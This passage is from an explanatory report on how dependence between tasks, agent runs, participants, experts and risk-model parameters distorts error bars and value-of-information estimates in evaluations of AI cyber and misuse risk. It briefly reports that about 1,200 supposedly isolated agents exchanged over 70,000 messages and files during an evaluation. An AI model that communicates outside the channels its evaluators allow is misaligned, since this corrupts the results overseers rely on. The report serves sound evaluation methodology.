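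These predictions describe a typical submission. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most submissions, and Qiu cautions that a value estimated for one model may not apply to another. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, because if every earlier model failed every task on every network, their results would reveal nothing about how much a more capable model's successes would cluster.

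A pilot also has to save more model calls than it uses. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 calls, while a full evaluation of 100 problems took 1,600. Such a pilot would be wasteful for a single evaluation but could be worthwhile for a developer who tests many versions of a model.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variation. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another maths benchmark, by subject and difficulty, and the formula again predicted the spread fairly well. But the spread arose because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels differed between samples. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. An evaluator should therefore fix the proportion of easy and hard tasks, which costs little, before paying for more networks.

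#### Why too few sources defeat the correction

Results from only a few sources aren't enough to show how much sources vary. Suppose an evaluator samples two repositories, A and B. Each bootstrap resample contains A twice, B twice or one of each, so the resampled averages all lie between A's score and B's. In about half of samples, both scores will be on the same side of the true average. The interval may then miss it, especially if the two scores are close together. If she samples only one repository, every resample contains that repository, so she learns nothing about the differences between repositories.

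On SWE-bench, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. Qiu got much better coverage by taking ρ from the pilot and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. When problems came from few sources, this method gave coverage of 93% to 98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

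The correction worked less well for pass@16, a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61. Sixteen attempts at a problem yield only a single yes or no, so Qiu couldn't separate luck from real differences between versions of a problem. The correction may also have left out features of the sampling plan that matter more for this score. Pilots with 24 questions instead of 15 raised coverage to 88% and 82%.

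Attackers can often retry, so an evaluator may care more about pass@16 than about the average success rate. Qiu recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated. An evaluator who needs a reliable interval would do better to spread the tasks over more sources.

### Runs that influence each other

When runs influence each other, the average can change as well as the error bar. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way into a network. If the agents are isolated, one will succeed on average. If any agent that finds the way in tells the others, there is a 63% chance that all 100 succeed and a 37% chance that none does. The evaluator would then record a success rate of 0% or 100%, and couldn't work out from either score alone that each agent had a 1% chance of finding the way in by itself.

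Agents can affect each other's runs even when the evaluator intends them to work separately. METR (2026) reported in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so their runs were not independent observations. Agents can also affect each other's runs without exchanging messages, for example if one leaves a password in a shared folder or slows down a server that the others need.

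The evaluator can reset the environment before every run, block connections between runs and search the logs for signs of contact. This costs money she could have spent on more runs, but extra runs are of little use if a single discovery can spread to all of them. If the agents did communicate, she should count all the agents that could have received the information as one observation.

She may also want to test agents working together, because an attacker could use many at once. She would then need to test several separate groups. If ten groups all failed, the 95% upper bound on a group's success rate would be about 26%, whether each group had ten agents or 1,000.

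### Shared causes in a risk model

Dependence can also distort a risk model, even if every parameter is right on average. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of completing each of four steps, while the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives 6%. The true chance of completing all four steps is 21%, because most attackers who get through the first step are skilled.

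The experts can avoid this error by estimating each step for attackers who completed the previous one, as Murray and colleagues ask them to. The chances in this example would then be 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which multiply to 21%. But an expert who imagines a typical attacker at every step would still underestimate the risk.

When an attacker has alternative routes, dependence has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, phishing worked 30% of the time and unpatched software 20%, which gave a 44% chance of entry if the two were independent. If every company with unpatched software was also vulnerable to phishing, the chance would be only 30%. Murray and colleagues assume that alternative routes are independent, so their OR rule overstates the chance of entry when the same companies are weak in several ways.

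An analyst can model a shared cause, such as attacker skill, by adding it to the network and letting it affect several steps. If the cause is unknown, she can use a copula, a function that links parameters while preserving their separate distributions. To keep their cyber models simple, Murray and colleagues left out copulas. They also didn't model a link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, though they expect easier attacks to attract more criminals.

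#### One benchmark behind many parameters

In SaferAI's cyber models, every expert estimate of AI's effect on a factor is based on either Cybench or BountyBench. Murray and colleagues also use the same selection of tasks from a benchmark for every factor linked to it. Sharing a benchmark captures some real dependence between factors. If better coding ability helps with two steps of an attack, the estimated probabilities of success at both steps rise with the benchmark score. But any flaw in the benchmark also affects many factors at once.

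Suppose a risk model multiplies ten factors, each with a log error of 0.3, or about 35%. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total log error would be 0.95, a factor of 2.6. If they all come from the same misleading evaluation score, they add up to a log error of 3.0, a factor of 20.

Weak elicitation is one way this could happen. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of underestimating a model's abilities would dominate every other parameter if they included it in the network. A check on elicitation could therefore be worth much more than its effect on any single parameter suggests. They could also enter a range of possible benchmark scores instead of a single score, which would carry the shared uncertainty through to every factor.

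Using more benchmarks would also help but would take much more expert time. With two benchmarks per factor, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations of tasks for each factor instead of five, so a ten-factor model would need 250 sets of estimates instead of 50. Murray and colleagues hope to avoid this extra work by combining several benchmarks into one underlying measure of ability.

#### Experts who make the same mistake

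The design effect applies to experts as well. If the errors of k experts have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of the nine people in SaferAI's study would be less accurate than that of two independent experts. Nobody knows the real correlation, because calculating it would require the true values of the parameters.

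The simulated experts probably overlap more, because one language model played all five. Murray and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds they gave it may have been too similar to produce different opinions. In an earlier check, the model's estimates for the same AI system differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between using Cybench and BountyBench results. This shows that its estimates are consistent, but a model that made the same mistake both times would also pass.

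Murray and colleagues also tested whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts hardly allowed for disagreement. Even a high correlation wouldn't reveal an error that the whole group shared.

Reviewers who start from a finished model may also share its assumptions. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build separate models before they try to agree. This would be expensive, but an evaluator could do it for the one or two parameters that matter most to the decision. That would probably add more than recruiting a tenth expert with the same background as the first nine.

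#### Correlation and the value of a test

In the worked example, learning the probability of success, p, was worth $23 million when the parameters were independent. The table shows how that value changes if the logarithms of two parameters are correlated but each parameter's own distribution stays the same. Restricting the model still costs $100 million.

| Correlation | Possible reason | Mean of R | Best option now | Value of learning p |
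|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $77M | Release | $23M |
| N and p, +0.5 | Easy attacks attract more criminals | $99M | Release | $46M |
| N and p, −0.5 | Frequent attacks lead to better defences | $60M | Release | $8M |
| p and H, +0.5 | Skilled attackers succeed more often and do more damage | $140M | Restrict | $50M |
| p and H, −0.5 | The easiest victims are small companies | $42M | Release | $0.1M |

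A positive correlation makes p more useful to learn, because a high p also suggests more attempts or more damage. When p and H have a correlation of −0.5, learning p is almost worthless, because a high p then implies that each attack does less damage and the expected harm hardly changes.

Correlation can also make it worthwhile to study a different parameter. If N and p have a correlation of 0.5, threat intelligence about the number of attempts is worth $32 million instead of $6 million, and it costs $0.3 million. About $10 million of the increase arises because the mean of R is now very close to the $100 million threshold, and the rest because the number of attempts is also evidence about p.

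These correlations are guesses, so an evaluator should recalculate the values using several different correlations before choosing a study. If the correlation between N and p is about 0.53, the mean of R reaches the developer's threshold.

#### Attacks that succeed together

Attacks can depend on each other too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper to SaferAI's method, notes that an attack can spread through connected systems.

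Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of succeeding and causing $50 million of damage. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds in about one year in three, and a year with ten or more successes is practically impossible. If all 20 rely on the same software flaw and succeed or fail together, 98% of years have no losses and 2% have losses of $1 billion.

The expected loss is $20 million a year in both cases, so a risk-neutral developer would make the same release decision. But a developer that restricts any model with more than a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage in a year would release the model in the independent case and restrict it in the other. For that developer, a study of how many companies use the same vulnerable software could be worth more than a better estimate of p.

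### A different best purchase

With $2.5 million to spend on the invented menu, the evaluator's best choice was the uplift trial and the incident data. The calculation behind that choice gave the trial a log error of 0.6 and did not account for dependence between participants.

Suppose the trial has ten groups of 16 people, each with its own laboratory and instructor, and the evaluator gives AI access to whole groups at a time. People in the same group share equipment, teaching and tips, so their results have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2, or 4, which means the sampling variance is four times what it would be if the results were independent. If all the trial's error comes from sampling, its log error doubles from 0.6 to 1.2.

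| Purchase | Cost | Value with independent participants | Value with a design effect of 4 | Latter value less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, incident data | $2.5M | $26.8M | $22.2M | $19.7M |
| Proxy, incident data, threat intelligence | $1.0M | $23.4M | $23.4M | $22.4M |
| All four studies | $3.0M | $29.4M | $26.6M | $23.6M |

The trial and the incident data together are now worth about $22 million, less than the three cheaper studies, which are worth $23 million. The evaluator should buy the cheaper studies and keep the remaining $1.5 million. If she could find another $0.5 million, she should add the trial to those three, because it would add $3.1 million of value for $2 million.

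Weaker dependence is enough to cause the reversal. After costs, the cheaper studies are the better choice once the design effect exceeds about 1.9, which requires a correlation of only 0.06 in groups of 16. With a design effect of 4, they are still better if sampling accounts for only half of the trial's original error variance. The trial's log error would then be 0.95, and the trial and incident data would be worth $21.5 million after costs.

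The same design effect would barely increase the automated proxy's error, because its log error of 1.5 comes almost entirely from translating a score into p. If its sampling error were like that of the 100 break-in runs, quadrupling the sampling variance would raise the total log error by less than 0.01.

If the incident reports were dependent because most came from a few criminal campaigns, and this doubled their log error from 1.6 to 3.2, the best purchase would change again, to the proxy, the trial and the threat intelligence, provided the trial's participants were independent. The evaluator should therefore ask how many separate campaigns a set of incident reports covers before paying for it.

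She could also redesign the trial to use 40 groups of four people, which would reduce the design effect to 1.6. The trial and incident data would then be worth $23.0 million after costs, about $0.5 million more than the cheaper studies. But extra laboratories and instructors could easily cost more than that, and her budget is already fully spent.

Giving AI access to half the people in each group might be cheaper. A good instructor would then help both halves, so most of the group's effect would cancel when the evaluator compared them. But participants with AI might pass its advice to those without it, which would make the measured uplift too small no matter how many people she recruited. The evaluator would have to keep the two halves apart during laboratory work or record how often they shared advice.
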